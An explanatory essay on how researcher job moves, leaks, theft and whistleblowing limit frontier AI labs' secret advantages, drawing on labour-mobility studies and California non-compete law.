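# Researcher mobility, leaks and whistleblowing as limits on secret AI advantages

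## What an AI developer can keep secret, and how secrets get out

A secret AI advantage is a lead in AI capability that rests on models, methods or results a developer has not released or published. Frontier laboratories, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, all have some such advantage at times, because every new model exists inside the company before customers see it. The people who built the model know at least partly how it works, and they change jobs and talk to friends at other companies. A few steal secrets, and a few report what they have seen to an authority or to the public. Researchers disagree about whether this keeps a developer from holding a large lead for long.

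*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines what happens when a company has strong reasons to limit an AI system to internal deployment, making it available only within the organisation that developed it. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest labour. A system that can do part of their work speeds up the development of the next system, which can do more of it, so the leading company pulls further ahead. Selling access would give rivals the same help, as AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* also notes. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) calls the advantages of automating scarce expertise "too valuable to forego". Stix and colleagues think it likely that a growing number of systems will stay internal, some perhaps for their whole service lives. In the extreme case, a company could gain economic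 and political power without anyone outside noticing or checking it.

How near that is depends on competition. Writing as a safety researcher outside the companies, Buck judged in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that competition pushes them to release models fairly soon after training and testing. Buck expects that pressure to weaken if one company becomes confident of a solid lead, for instance because its own AI systems are speeding up its research.

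The reply to the worry about secret AI advantages is that staff will carry the knowledge elsewhere. An early statement of this reply appears in a leaked Google memo, which Fortune (2023) attributed to the engineer Luke Sernau. The research firm SemiAnalysis published it in 2023 under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, but disagreed with it. Sernau wrote that Google's researchers were leaving for other companies "on a regular cadence", so Google should assume that those companies knew everything it knew, and secrecy was pointless until the departures stopped. He made this point in passing, while arguing mostly that open-source developers would overtake both Google and OpenAI. He gave no evidence about what the researchers took with them or what their new employers did with it.

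"Everything we know" is also too broad, because a researcher who moves to a rival can take some kinds of secret easily and others hardly at all. The reply works only to the extent that people can carry what the rival lacks.

### Five kinds of secret

A developer can withhold a model's weights, its source code, algorithmic insights, tacit knowledge, and the bare fact that a capability exists.

Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. They are the product of all the computing power, processed data and improvements in method that went into training. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes a warning from RAND, an American research organisation, that a thief could in some cases use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. The thief needs far fewer chips than the training took, and no training data.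 An early example was Meta's LLaMA model, which Meta launched on 24 February 2023 without making the weights public. Someone leaked them within about a week. By 13 March, according to the timeline in the Google memo, outsiders had the model running on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, and could train it to follow instructions on a single consumer graphics card. Stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind the current model, but they do not give the thief the next one.

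Source code covers the programs that prepare the data, run the training and serve the finished model. A rival that obtained it could skip a lot of engineering, but would still need the chips, data and money for a training run, and engineers able to adapt unfamiliar code to its own machines. The law firm Fenwick's guide, *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, lists code among the assets that a competitor might otherwise need years and billions of dollars to replicate.

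An algorithmic insight is knowledge of a method that gets more capability from the same computing power, such as a training recipe or a better way of cleaning data. The computing power language models need to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that drew on 20 experts. At that rate, the computing power needed falls nearly threefold in a year (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8).

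A rival that learns a leader's methods still lacks the leader's computing power. Suppose the leader has twice the rival's computing power and methods three times as efficient, which together give it six times the rival's effective computing power. If a recruit brings the rival every one of those methods, the leader's advantage falls from six times to two. (This assumes that a method is worth the same at every scale, which is a simplification.) An insight is therefore worth most to a company that already has chips, data and engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat this as the main contrast with weights, which let their holder use one model immediately, whereas an insight helps a capable holder build a series of models. They make a partial exception for techniques that need little computing power and are applied after the main training, such as fine-tuning and prompting methods, which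 a small team could use on a model that is already public.

A secret's value doesn't depend on its size. According to the experts RAND consulted, the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, is compact enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that a person has but has not written down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and *Hivemind* (2026), a paper on sharing know-how inside organisations, counts awareness of past failures as part of tacit knowledge. In AI research, failures are expensive. The Chinese developer DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run of its V3 model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and trial experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total hardware spending at well over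 $500 million. The figures are not directly comparable, since hardware serves many runs and models, but they suggest how much spending lies behind one successful run. Somebody who remembers which experiments failed can save a new employer the cost of repeating them, but the employer has to hire that person and supply the chips to work with. A commenter on Buck's post argued that reading all of a laboratory's internal information would teach less than running one's own experiments there.

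A developer can also keep secret the mere fact that a capability exists. By Buck's count, OpenAI kept o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, secret for about ten months before releasing it in September 2024. A rival that knew the approach worked could have moved researchers and chips onto it, but would still have had to find the method, gather the data and pay for the training. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew. Knowing that a capability exists may be most of what a regulator needs, because a regulator does not have to build it.

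### Who carries what, and to whom

People who change jobs take mainly insights and tacit knowledge with them to direct competitors. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported that Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the paper that introduced the transformer, was leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Two days after his announcement, the Nobel laureate John Jumper said that he was leaving for Anthropic. A single departure can transfer a lot of information. Buck guesses that being a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outsider and the company's chief executive, even though companies keep some projects from most of their staff.

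Where researchers take information matters as much as how much they take. Another commenter on the same post had the impression that far more information flows between laboratories than from laboratories to open-source developers, and that companies have kept many trade secrets from the wider research world. That impression fits Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, which describes a few companies hiring from the same small pool. If the commenter is right, job moves make it harder for one company to dominate but do much less to prevent several companies from dominating together.

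A leak is an unauthorised disclosure, deliberate or accidental, made outside protected reporting routes. Most leaks are probably small. The experts in the RAND study worried chiefly about human sources, including employees who give things away in casual conversation or conference talks, and Buck describes picking up "great gossip" about one company from friends at another. These conversations and talks spread rumours, results, and tricks short enough to say aloud. Whole models rarely leak, though LLaMA is a well-known case. Recipients range from friends in the field to journalists, and the Google memo surfaced on a public Discord server.

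Nobody can memorize a model's weights or tens of thousands of lines of code, so a person who wants to steal them must copy them, usually for a recipient such as a rival company or a foreign state. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that many people have access to a large model's weights because training it takes many teams. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing names insiders, applicants who use a false identity, and employees under outside pressure as possible routes to its proprietary information. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, so the entry is not evidence that anyone has obtained the information in these ways.

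A whistleblower is an insider who reports danger or wrongdoing to an authority, the employer's own reporting channel or the public. Such a report is useful for revealing that a system exists, what it can do and how the company has behaved, and a training recipe would add little. Outsiders have few other ways to learn about a company's secret systems and conduct. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) finds no standard procedure for reporting on models that companies use only internally, although Buck says that a Californian law, SB 53, requires reports on their risks to a state office every three months.

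Whether a disclosure is a leak or whistleblowing depends on how it is made and who receives it, as well as on its content. Riley (2026) reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material. Disclosing the same kind of material to an authority in a protected report might have counted as whistleblowing.

| Channel | What it usually carries | Who usually receives it |
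|---|---|---|
| Job moves | Insights and tacit knowledge: how to build the system | Rival laboratories |
| Leaks | Rumours, results, short descriptions of methods; rarely weights | Friends in the field, journalists, the public |
| Theft | Weights, code, internal documents | A rival company or a foreign state |
| Whistleblowing | That a system exists, its dangers, the company's conduct | Authorities, sometimes the public |

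These channels limit a secret lead in different ways. A researcher who changes jobs shrinks the lead by helping a rival build something comparable. A whistleblower gives a government the chance to act on the lead without shrinking it.

### Why changing jobs is lawful and taking files is not

A trade secret is, in general terms, information that has value because others do not generally know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Misappropriation is the unlawful acquisition, disclosure or use of that information. Researchers who join a competitor bring their skill and general experience, which the law treats as their own. But if they copy a code repository on the way out, they take something that belongs to their former employer, and the copying can be unlawful even if the new employer never opens the files.

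A detailed recipe that someone remembers falls between these, and it can still be a trade secret. Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI shows where a company may try to draw the line. Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, but the allegation it reports from Apple is that OpenAI used internal Apple codenames to extract confidential information from prospective hires.

### Catching up without an insider

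Rivals can also catch up without help from insiders. The easiest way was once to read published research. Google published the transformer paper in 2017, and Semafor wrote in February 2024 that the paper's wide circulation had sped up the development of large language models, including OpenAI's GPT. By then, Google was sharing little about the inner workings of its Gemini models, and OpenAI was releasing very little about its most advanced work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also reports that such insights increasingly go unpublished because of commercial interests.

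Independent rediscovery is harder for a company to prevent. Buck says people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. These laws describe how best to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more data. Buck does not say whether people at the two companies had worked the laws out themselves or heard about them, and an outsider would struggle to tell. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others perhaps for years.

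Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another to give it some of the other's abilities. In March 2023 a group from several universities built a model named Vicuna partly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Training it cost $300. Its makers claimed that it roughly matched Google's chatbot of the time, on a test that even the admiring Google memo called suspect. Distillation also complicates a popular argument that laboratories have few secrets left. Buck observes that open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, are not far behind the closed ones, and infers that the closed developers' methods cannot be so special. But Buck adds in a footnote that open-weight developers probably distilled a good deal, in which case their models' abilities make their methods look closer to the frontier than they are.

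Outsiders cannot distil a model or study its behaviour for hints of how it works if they have no access to its outputs. If a developer withheld its best system and published nothing, rivals would have to rediscover its methods or learn them from its current or former staff. The limits on its secret advantage would then depend largely on those people, and there may be fewer of them if AI systems take over more of the research.

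## How researchers carry knowledge from one laboratory to another

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote, "Mobility of personnel among firms provides a way of spreading information." He thought that legal rights could stop only part of this spread, because an item of information is hard to define and to distinguish from similar ones. Singh and Agrawal (2010) quote Arrow at the start of *Recruiting for Ideas*, which measures how much companies use what their recruits invented before joining. His point applies strongly to AI laboratories, where much of what a researcher knows about training a model consists of small choices that nobody has named or written down.

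### A job move, step by step

A company can learn about a rival's work before hiring anyone from it. Interviewers ask candidates about past work, partly to check that they did it. Even a fairly guarded answer can reveal which problems the candidate's employer is working on, how many people it has assigned to them, and whether the candidate thinks the work is going well. A company that interviews ten people from one rival hears ten such answers, even if it hires only one of them. Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw out prospective hires at this stage. A codename would help because a candidate who hears it may assume that the interviewer already knows about the project.

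In the first months, the recruit reads the new employer's code, plans and results, and notices where they differ from the old employer's. If the new laboratory filters its training data in a way that the old one gave up a year ago, the recruit can spot this without having memorised anything, because seeing the method is enough of a reminder. A recruit who refuses to describe a former employer's methods may still reveal something about them, because the recruit has to argue for some of the new employer's plans and against others, and colleagues can draw conclusions from those arguments.

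The recruit then helps to choose what to try next, which matters because a laboratory has more ideas than it has computing time to test. Suppose it has 20 ideas for making training more efficient, only one of which works, and each takes a week to test. Testing them in random order, the laboratory will need 10.5 weeks on average to find the good one. A recruit who remembers that 15 of the 20 failed elsewhere cuts the average to three weeks. Knowledge of failures can therefore be valuable even if the recruit hasn't copied any files and doesn't know which idea works.

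A recruit's memories of what failed can also mislead. An idea that failed on one company's data or on a smaller model may succeed on another company's data or on a larger model. If the recruit dismisses the idea because of the earlier failure, the new laboratory may never test it.

*AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) describes engineers' sense of "what works, what breaks", which they acquire by running experiments and which models and documentation do not capture. Engineers can take this knowledge to another laboratory without copying any files, though the law may still protect some of it.

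### Why a team carries more than one person

At a large laboratory, different people clean the data, design the model, keep thousands of chips working together and train the finished model to follow instructions. According to The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google*, so few researchers have trained a frontier model from end to end that every hire is visibly somebody else's loss. A recruit who knows one part of the work can improve that part at the new laboratory. But the parts have to fit together, and a training recipe tuned for one mixture of data may do badly on another. Three recruits who worked on neighbouring parts know how those parts fitted together. They also know which of each other's warnings to take seriously, something strangers would need time to learn.

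Companies sometimes hire in groups. In June 2025 Meta took Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai together from OpenAI's Zurich office, according to Keenable's *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025*, a list compiled from public reports, which credits Reuters. In other cases colleagues follow a well-known researcher who leaves. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked on the protein-structure system AlphaFold, joined Anthropic shortly after John Jumper announced his move there. Of the 29 named authors on the AlphaFold2 paper, 13 have since left DeepMind, according to Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff, although its count does not show that they went to the same place.

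When a team leaves, it also sets back the laboratory it came from. Axios notes that research programmes depend on trust and long working relationships, and frequent departures interrupt projects. A move from the leading laboratory to a rival can therefore shrink the lead both by helping the rival and by slowing the leader.

### The moves of 2025 and 2026

Meta hired heavily from OpenAI in the summer of 2025. In June, Meta paid $14.8 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and Scale's Alexandr Wang joined Meta as part of the deal to run a new superintelligence laboratory, according to Parekh's *AI*, a newsletter post on the contest for staff. Meta then offered researchers signing packages worth more than $100 million and hired five from OpenAI within a short period. Wang and colleagues cite reports of offers between $200 million and $500 million.

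Several of these expensive recruits soon left, and Axios reports that some went to OpenAI. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Meta and back can carry knowledge in both directions, so Meta's spending on recruits may have brought knowledge to OpenAI as well as to Meta.

Barret Zoph has moved repeatedly among the same few companies. He spent six years at Google Brain, a research group that Google merged with DeepMind in 2023, and then became OpenAI's vice president of research for post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Kahn (2026) describes his next moves in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*. In 2024 Zoph left to found Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. He left that company early in 2026, in disputed circumstances, and returned to OpenAI as head of enterprise sales, but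 had left again by June. On 26 August he said he would join Google DeepMind as vice president of research, according to Reuters' *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google* (2026).

Zoph presumably knows a lot about how OpenAI trained its models up to 2024 and about what Thinking Machines tried afterwards. It is less clear how much he learned about OpenAI's research in 2026, because his job there was then in sales. Job titles and dates help in judging what a person could have taken to another lab, but headlines about departures usually omit them.

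Jumper announced his move to Anthropic in June 2026. Singh's *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic* quotes a DeepMind spokesperson's statement to Reuters, which thanked him for his work and wished him well. Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold and then studied how proteins bind to one another and to drugs. Kahn connects the hire with Anthropic's stated plan to do more in biology. Jumper's knowledge may therefore help Anthropic more with building scientific tools than with matching how Google trains its Gemini models. Noam Shazeer, who left for OpenAI in the same week, had been one of Gemini's leaders and is much better placed to know how Google trains them.

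Product staff move too. Mint's *Who is Cat Wu?* reports that Catherine Wu, who led the product side of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, joined OpenAI days after leaving Anthropic, while OpenAI was trying to strengthen its competing tool. A product leader may know little about training recipes but a good deal about what business customers want and which features disappointed them.

Individual moves like these are easier to establish than totals. Three lists by Keenable, compiled from public reports and covering roughly the same 20 months from January 2025, contain 21, 27 and 51 moves. Part of the difference arises because the lists cover different organisations. The list of 27 covers six laboratories, whereas *Half of all frontier-lab moves ended at Meta*, which lists 51, covers organisations developing frontier general-purpose models more broadly. The evidence is also thin. Keenable concedes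 that 14 of the 21 moves in the shortest list rest on a single source. It also dates Zoph's move to Thinking Machines to February 2025, whereas Kahn reports that he left OpenAI in 2024.

### Leavers who found their own laboratories

Some researchers take their knowledge to companies they start themselves. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, later founded Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati, also formerly of OpenAI, then founded Thinking Machines. Founders have more freedom than recruits to use what they remember because they do not have to fit it into an existing research plan. They can build their programme around what worked at the old laboratory and leave out what failed.

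Researchers who leave to found companies start without chips, though investors have been willing to give well-known researchers the money for them. David Silver, who led work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, left DeepMind after nearly 13 years and raised $1.1 billion in the first funding round for his London company, Ineffable Intelligence, as Nolan reports. Two more DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, had left in 2024 to found Reflection AI.

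A new company may not remain a separate competitor. Shazeer left Google in 2021 and co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI with his colleague Daniel de Freitas. In 2024 Google brought both men back, along with whatever they had learned outside, in a deal that included a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, and several colleagues left to start a company in which Google will invest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). The investment may not give Google access to the new company's methods, but it makes the company a less obvious rival.

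Thinking Machines has lost roughly a third of its founding team, The Next Web reports. Two co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026, while the company was raising money at valuations that climbed from $12 billion towards a reported $50 billion. Lilian Weng later became the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. Axios, citing The Information, reports that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to improve later generations of AI. Sutskever's company lost its chief executive to Meta. Anthropic is the only one of the three laboratories founded by former OpenAI employees that has clearly become a frontier competitor, and by 2026 it was attracting more of the researchers who left DeepMind than any other company.

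### What economists can trace

Economists have mostly used patents to trace the knowledge that people carry between jobs. Each patent names its inventors and cites earlier patents, so a researcher can follow an inventor from one company to the next and count how often the new employer's patents cite the inventor's earlier work.

Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut used this method on the semiconductor industry in 1999, in a study that Singh and Agrawal count among the first of its kind. They found that knowledge tended to stay local in regions where engineers moved more often between local firms, meaning that later inventions there drew more on earlier inventions from nearby. The finding fitted an older picture of Silicon Valley. AnnaLee Saxenian's 1994 book reports that electronics companies there lost on average more than 35% of their employees a year in the 1970s.

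Such a correlation can arise even if recruits bring no knowledge with them. A company that decides to enter a field will start citing work in it and hiring people from it at about the same time. Good inventions also attract citations and bring their inventors job offers.

Singh and Agrawal tried to separate these explanations. They took patents that inventors had obtained before changing employers and matched each with a similar patent from the same year and technical class. Then they counted how often the hiring company cited the two, before and after the move. Hiring companies turned out to cite their future recruits' patents more than the matched ones even before hiring anyone, so a simple comparison after the move would have exaggerated the effect. The study therefore compared changes:

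effect of the hire = (change in citations to the recruit's patents) − (change in citations to the matched patents)

On this measure, hiring an inventor was associated with an increase of about 202% in the company's use of the inventor's earlier ideas. The figure is 219% in Singh and Agrawal's published version (2011). The absolute numbers are small. A given company's citations to a given patent rose from 0.0140 to 0.0396 a year, or from about one every 71 years to about one every 25. The matching reduces the problem of companies hiring in fields they already plan to enter, but both economists acknowledge that it can't eliminate the problem, because inventors weren't assigned to companies at random.

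Almost half of the increase came from recruits building on their own earlier work. Inventors at the new company who had not collaborated with the recruit accounted for only about a third. The recruit's share stayed high for years, although Singh and Agrawal had expected it to shrink as colleagues picked up the ideas. If AI laboratories work in a similar way, a researcher who leaves after a few months takes much of the benefit with them. The management scholar Margaret Peteraf made this point in 1993 about an imaginary Nobel Prize winner with no special ties to an employer: "his perfect mobility makes him an unlikely source of sustainable advantage".

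Patents are a doubtful guide to secret AI methods, however, because they are public, and the hiring companies could have read about every one of these inventions without employing the inventor. A rival cannot read an unpublished training recipe, so hiring someone who knows it might matter more than the patent studies suggest. But a recruit can freely discuss the ideas in a published patent and may have a legal duty to keep a training recipe secret, which would make the effect of hiring smaller. Patent citations cannot show which of these differences matters more.

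Wang and colleagues studied AI workers directly and measured company output instead of citations. They used more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to map AI workers' moves among over 16,000 American companies. They then estimated a production function, a formula that relates a company's output to its capital and labour, and included the AI investments of the companies each firm had hired from. Companies gained from those outside investments, and the gain was two to three times as large as the equivalent gain from hiring ordinary IT workers, after allowing for the number of workers. To get better evidence of causation, the study also used differences in how strictly American states enforce non-compete clauses.

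Recruits brought large gains if they came from companies with few layers of management and a habit of constant experiment, but little otherwise. Wang and colleagues suggest that such companies produce generalists, who have seen how the different parts of the work fit together. If the same is true at frontier laboratories, rivals would gain less by hiring researchers who had each seen only a narrow part of the work. However, most companies in the sample were far from the frontier of AI, and raising productivity at an ordinary employer is different from catching up with a secret model.

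### Whether turnover prevents a single winner

One optimistic conclusion from all this movement is that job changes have kept any single company from becoming the only provider of advanced AI. Sernau's 2023 memo contained only the premise that people who leave take what they know to other companies. Anthropic is the best evidence for the stronger conclusion, because OpenAI would have had at least one fewer serious competitor if Anthropic's founders had stayed there.

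Secrecy may also encourage researchers to leave and take their knowledge with them. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that DeepMind had trouble keeping staff at the same time as these rules were in place, and Zeki's researchers think the rules made the laboratory less attractive to people who wanted to publish. Current and former staff also mentioned low morale, rivals' cash offers and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public, so it is uncertain how much the publishing rules alone contributed.

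Researchers mostly circulate among a few rich laboratories. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to three companies: Anthropic (25%), Meta (21%) and OpenAI (14%). The Next Web describes frontier laboratories as largely staffed by "the same few hundred people". This turnover does little to stop several companies from dominating together.

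The flow between those companies is also uneven. According to Zeki, Anthropic hired 22 people in these roles in 2025 for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. A company that recruits from all its rivals and loses few of its own people learns more than it gives away, so turnover could widen its lead. The ratios exaggerate this somewhat, partly because Anthropic's research and engineering staff has been growing by about 152% a year, which raises its ratio however many people leave. Also, one well-placed leaver can take an important method to a rival.

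*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million employment records to track workers who left AI jobs for other companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The 10% of companies that hired the most took 73.0% of these workers in 2022, up from 55.8% in 2010. In the American data, a company with twice as many past AI hires as another attracted slightly more than twice as many new ones.

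But leading positions were less secure in AI than elsewhere. Li and colleagues ranked companies by a score that gives more weight to recruits from employers that are important destinations, and called the top tenth the core. In the United States, an average of 72.6% of the core kept its place from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% when the ranking was based on moves from jobs outside AI. This gives the optimist some support, because companies outside the leading group could break into it. However, the study covers only publicly listed companies, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, and it ends in 2022, before most of the events the claim is about. It also doesn't measure whether knowledge moved with the workers.

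A known hire does not prove that the recruit brought a method to the new employer. Proving it would require evidence that the old employer had the method, that the new employer lacked it before the hire, and that the new employer used it afterwards because of the recruit. Outsiders almost never see any of this. Neither Google nor Zoph has said what he will work on. Lawsuits such as xAI's against OpenAI are among the few ways such evidence might become public.

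Wang and colleagues take Meta's experience as a sign that hiring top researchers does not automatically make an organisation capable. Meta made some of the largest offers in the industry in 2025, and that October it laid off more than 600 people from its AI division. Competition can also come from companies outside the leading American laboratories. In June 2026, according to Kahn, Google's best models often ranked below those of the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax on public leaderboards, as well as below OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Distillation, published research and the Chinese companies' own work could explain their progress even if no researchers had left American laboratories.

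Departures created at least one frontier laboratory and let companies that already have chips learn from one another, but nobody has shown that OpenAI or Google would have had the field to itself if everyone had stayed. Researcher moves may also spread less of an advantage in future. Some researchers told Axios that they have a shrinking window to earn a premium for their expertise, because AI systems may eventually do more of the work of improving AI. If they are right, rivals will have less to gain from hiring them when a secret lead could grow fastest.

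## Why non-compete clauses fail in California, and what employers use instead

A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a rival for a time after leaving. California has refused to enforce most non-competes since 1872, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. If they could hold their researchers to such a clause for even a year, many of the moves of 2025 and 2026 would have happened later or not at all.

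### The Californian rule

Section 16600 of the California Business and Professions Code (2024) makes a contract void to the extent that it restrains anyone from "engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind". Until 1872, California courts followed the common law and upheld a restraint if it was reasonable, as courts in many American states still do. The legislature abandoned that test when it enacted a civil code that year, according to a California Supreme Court passage quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 699 (Caballero)* (2023).

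Federal courts later read an exception into the rule for clauses that closed off only a small part of a person's market. The California Supreme Court rejected that exception in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008). Raymond Edwards was a tax manager in the accounting firm's Los Angeles office. According to Quimbee's *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP*, a summary for law students, his contract let him keep working as an accountant after he left, but for 18 months he could not serve clients he had worked for at the firm, and for 12 months he could not serve any client of the Los Angeles office. The court held that these limits were void too. GMSR's *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP*, an account by the law firm that represented Edwards, adds that the court disapproved earlier state decisions that had even implied an exception for narrow restraints.

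An AI company therefore can't make a non-compete clause enforceable by drafting it narrowly. Even a clause that only barred a researcher from working on language model training at three named rivals for six months would be void.

Employers kept using void clauses, and employees who didn't know the law sometimes obeyed them. California responded with two laws that took effect in January 2024. SB 699 (2023) makes a void non-compete unenforceable "regardless of where and when the contract was signed". An employer that tries to enforce one commits a civil violation, and the worker can sue for damages, a court order and legal fees. AB 1076 (2023) makes it unlawful to include a void non-compete in an employment contract. It also required employers to write individually, by 14 February 2024, to current staff and anyone employed since the start of 2022 to say that their non-competes were void. The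 penalty can reach $2,500 for each violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's Noncompete Law Has Immediate Effects for Business*.

SB 699 matters to AI companies because they recruit worldwide. Suppose a researcher signs a non-compete in London and then accepts a job in San Francisco. Under SB 699, the clause has no force in California, and the former employer breaks California law by trying to enforce it. But an English court isn't bound by a California statute and could still order the researcher to keep to the contract. Someone with a home or family in England might be unwilling to ignore that order.

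The main exceptions to section 16600 concern people who sell a business or leave a partnership or limited liability company. The 2005 edition of the California Business and Professions Code allows a non-compete for an owner who sells the goodwill of a business or disposes of all their shares in it, and also when the company sells substantially all its assets together with its goodwill. A laboratory that buys a start-up outright can therefore stop the founders from competing with it for a time. A laboratory that licenses the start-up's technology and hires its founders, as Google did with Character.AI in 2024, may not be able to, because the founders may not have sold anything the exception covers.

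Section 16600 leaves trade secret law in place, so a researcher who is free to join a rival may still have to keep a training recipe secret. But California courts have rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine, under which a judge can block someone from taking a new job if they could not do it without using their old employer's secrets.

### Whether the rule built Silicon Valley

In the 1970s the electronics companies along Route 128, a highway around Boston, competed closely with those in Silicon Valley. By the 1990s Silicon Valley was far ahead. Saxenian, in her 1994 book, credited the Valley's open, job-hopping culture. Ronald Gilson, a law professor, argued in 1999 that this culture depended on California's refusal to enforce non-competes, which Massachusetts did enforce.

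He argues that what is good for one company conflicts with what is good for all of them. A company gains when it hires engineers who have learned something at a rival and loses when its own engineers leave, so it wants to restrict its own staff while its rivals' staff stay free to move. But if non-competes are enforceable, every company can use them, so few engineers move and little knowledge spreads. In California no company could enforce them. Each lost some secrets, but it could also hire people who knew other companies' secrets, and former employees could start new companies.

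Comparing Silicon Valley with Boston can't prove that California's rule against non-competes caused Silicon Valley's success. The two regions differed in many other ways, and the same rule applied in Fresno without producing a technology industry there. Mondaq's *Non-competes*, a lawyers' note on reform in Britain, expresses doubt that anyone can say with certainty whether the rule caused Silicon Valley's success or merely coincided with it.

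In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) tested whether Californian engineers change jobs more often. They used the monthly Current Population Survey, a US government household survey, to follow college-educated men in the computer industry. Those in Silicon Valley changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California, by about 0.8 percentage points a month, or roughly 40% of the average rate. Computer workers elsewhere in California moved about as often as those in Silicon Valley, which suggests that state law contributed and that the cause was not specific to the Valley.

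Outside the computer industry, though, Californians moved no more often than other Americans, despite being covered by the same law. Fallick and colleagues' model predicted this, because in it job-hopping is worthwhile in industries whose products, like computers, consist of parts that different companies can improve independently. If they are right, the law allows mobility, but people move more only where their industry rewards it. AI research probably rewards it, given what laboratories have offered to recruit people.

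Michigan provided a better test, because its law changed while its industries stayed much the same. The state had long banned non-competes, but in 1985 it repealed the ban, apparently by accident, while rewriting its antitrust law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) used patent records to follow inventors before and after the repeal, both in Michigan and in states that still did not enforce non-competes. Michigan inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers, relative to the others. The fall was steeper among inventors whose skills were specific to one company and among specialists in narrow fields. Many frontier AI researchers are such specialists. Marx and colleagues later found that more inventors left Michigan after the change, so enforceable non-competes may have driven some inventors out of the state.

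### Non-competes and invention

Two recent studies examine the amount of invention as well as job changes. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, scored how easily employers could enforce non-competes in each American state each year from 1991 to 2014. Most changes in the scores came from court decisions that set precedents, which makes it less likely that states changed their law because of how their inventors were doing. The study then compared patenting before and after a state's first change in enforceability with patenting in other states, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited more often.

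Where enforcement became easier by an average amount, weighted patenting fell by 16–18%. The drop grew over time and lasted at least ten years.

Reinmuth and Rockall (2024), in *Innovation through Labor Mobility*, reached a similar result with a different record of legal changes. They scored each state's law on seven weighted questions, scaled the total to run from 0 to 1, and studied 26 changes between 1991 and 2016. An average-sized rise in enforceability, 0.09 points, was associated with 13% less patenting and 22% less movement of inventors between employers. After Ohio's supreme court suddenly made non-competes easier to enforce in March 2004, patenting there fell below that of a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states chosen to track Ohio before the decision. Moves between employers within Ohio also fell.

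Patent counts may be a poor measure of invention here, because a company whose engineers can't leave has less to fear from keeping an invention secret and might file fewer patents while inventing just as much. But Johnson and colleagues found that patenting also fell among makers of drugs and medical devices, which patent almost everything because rivals can take their products apart. Nor did companies report more use of valuable trade secrets after the law changed. These findings make it less likely that secrecy explains the whole drop in patenting, but they don't rule this out for AI laboratories, which keep many of their methods secret and don't patent them.

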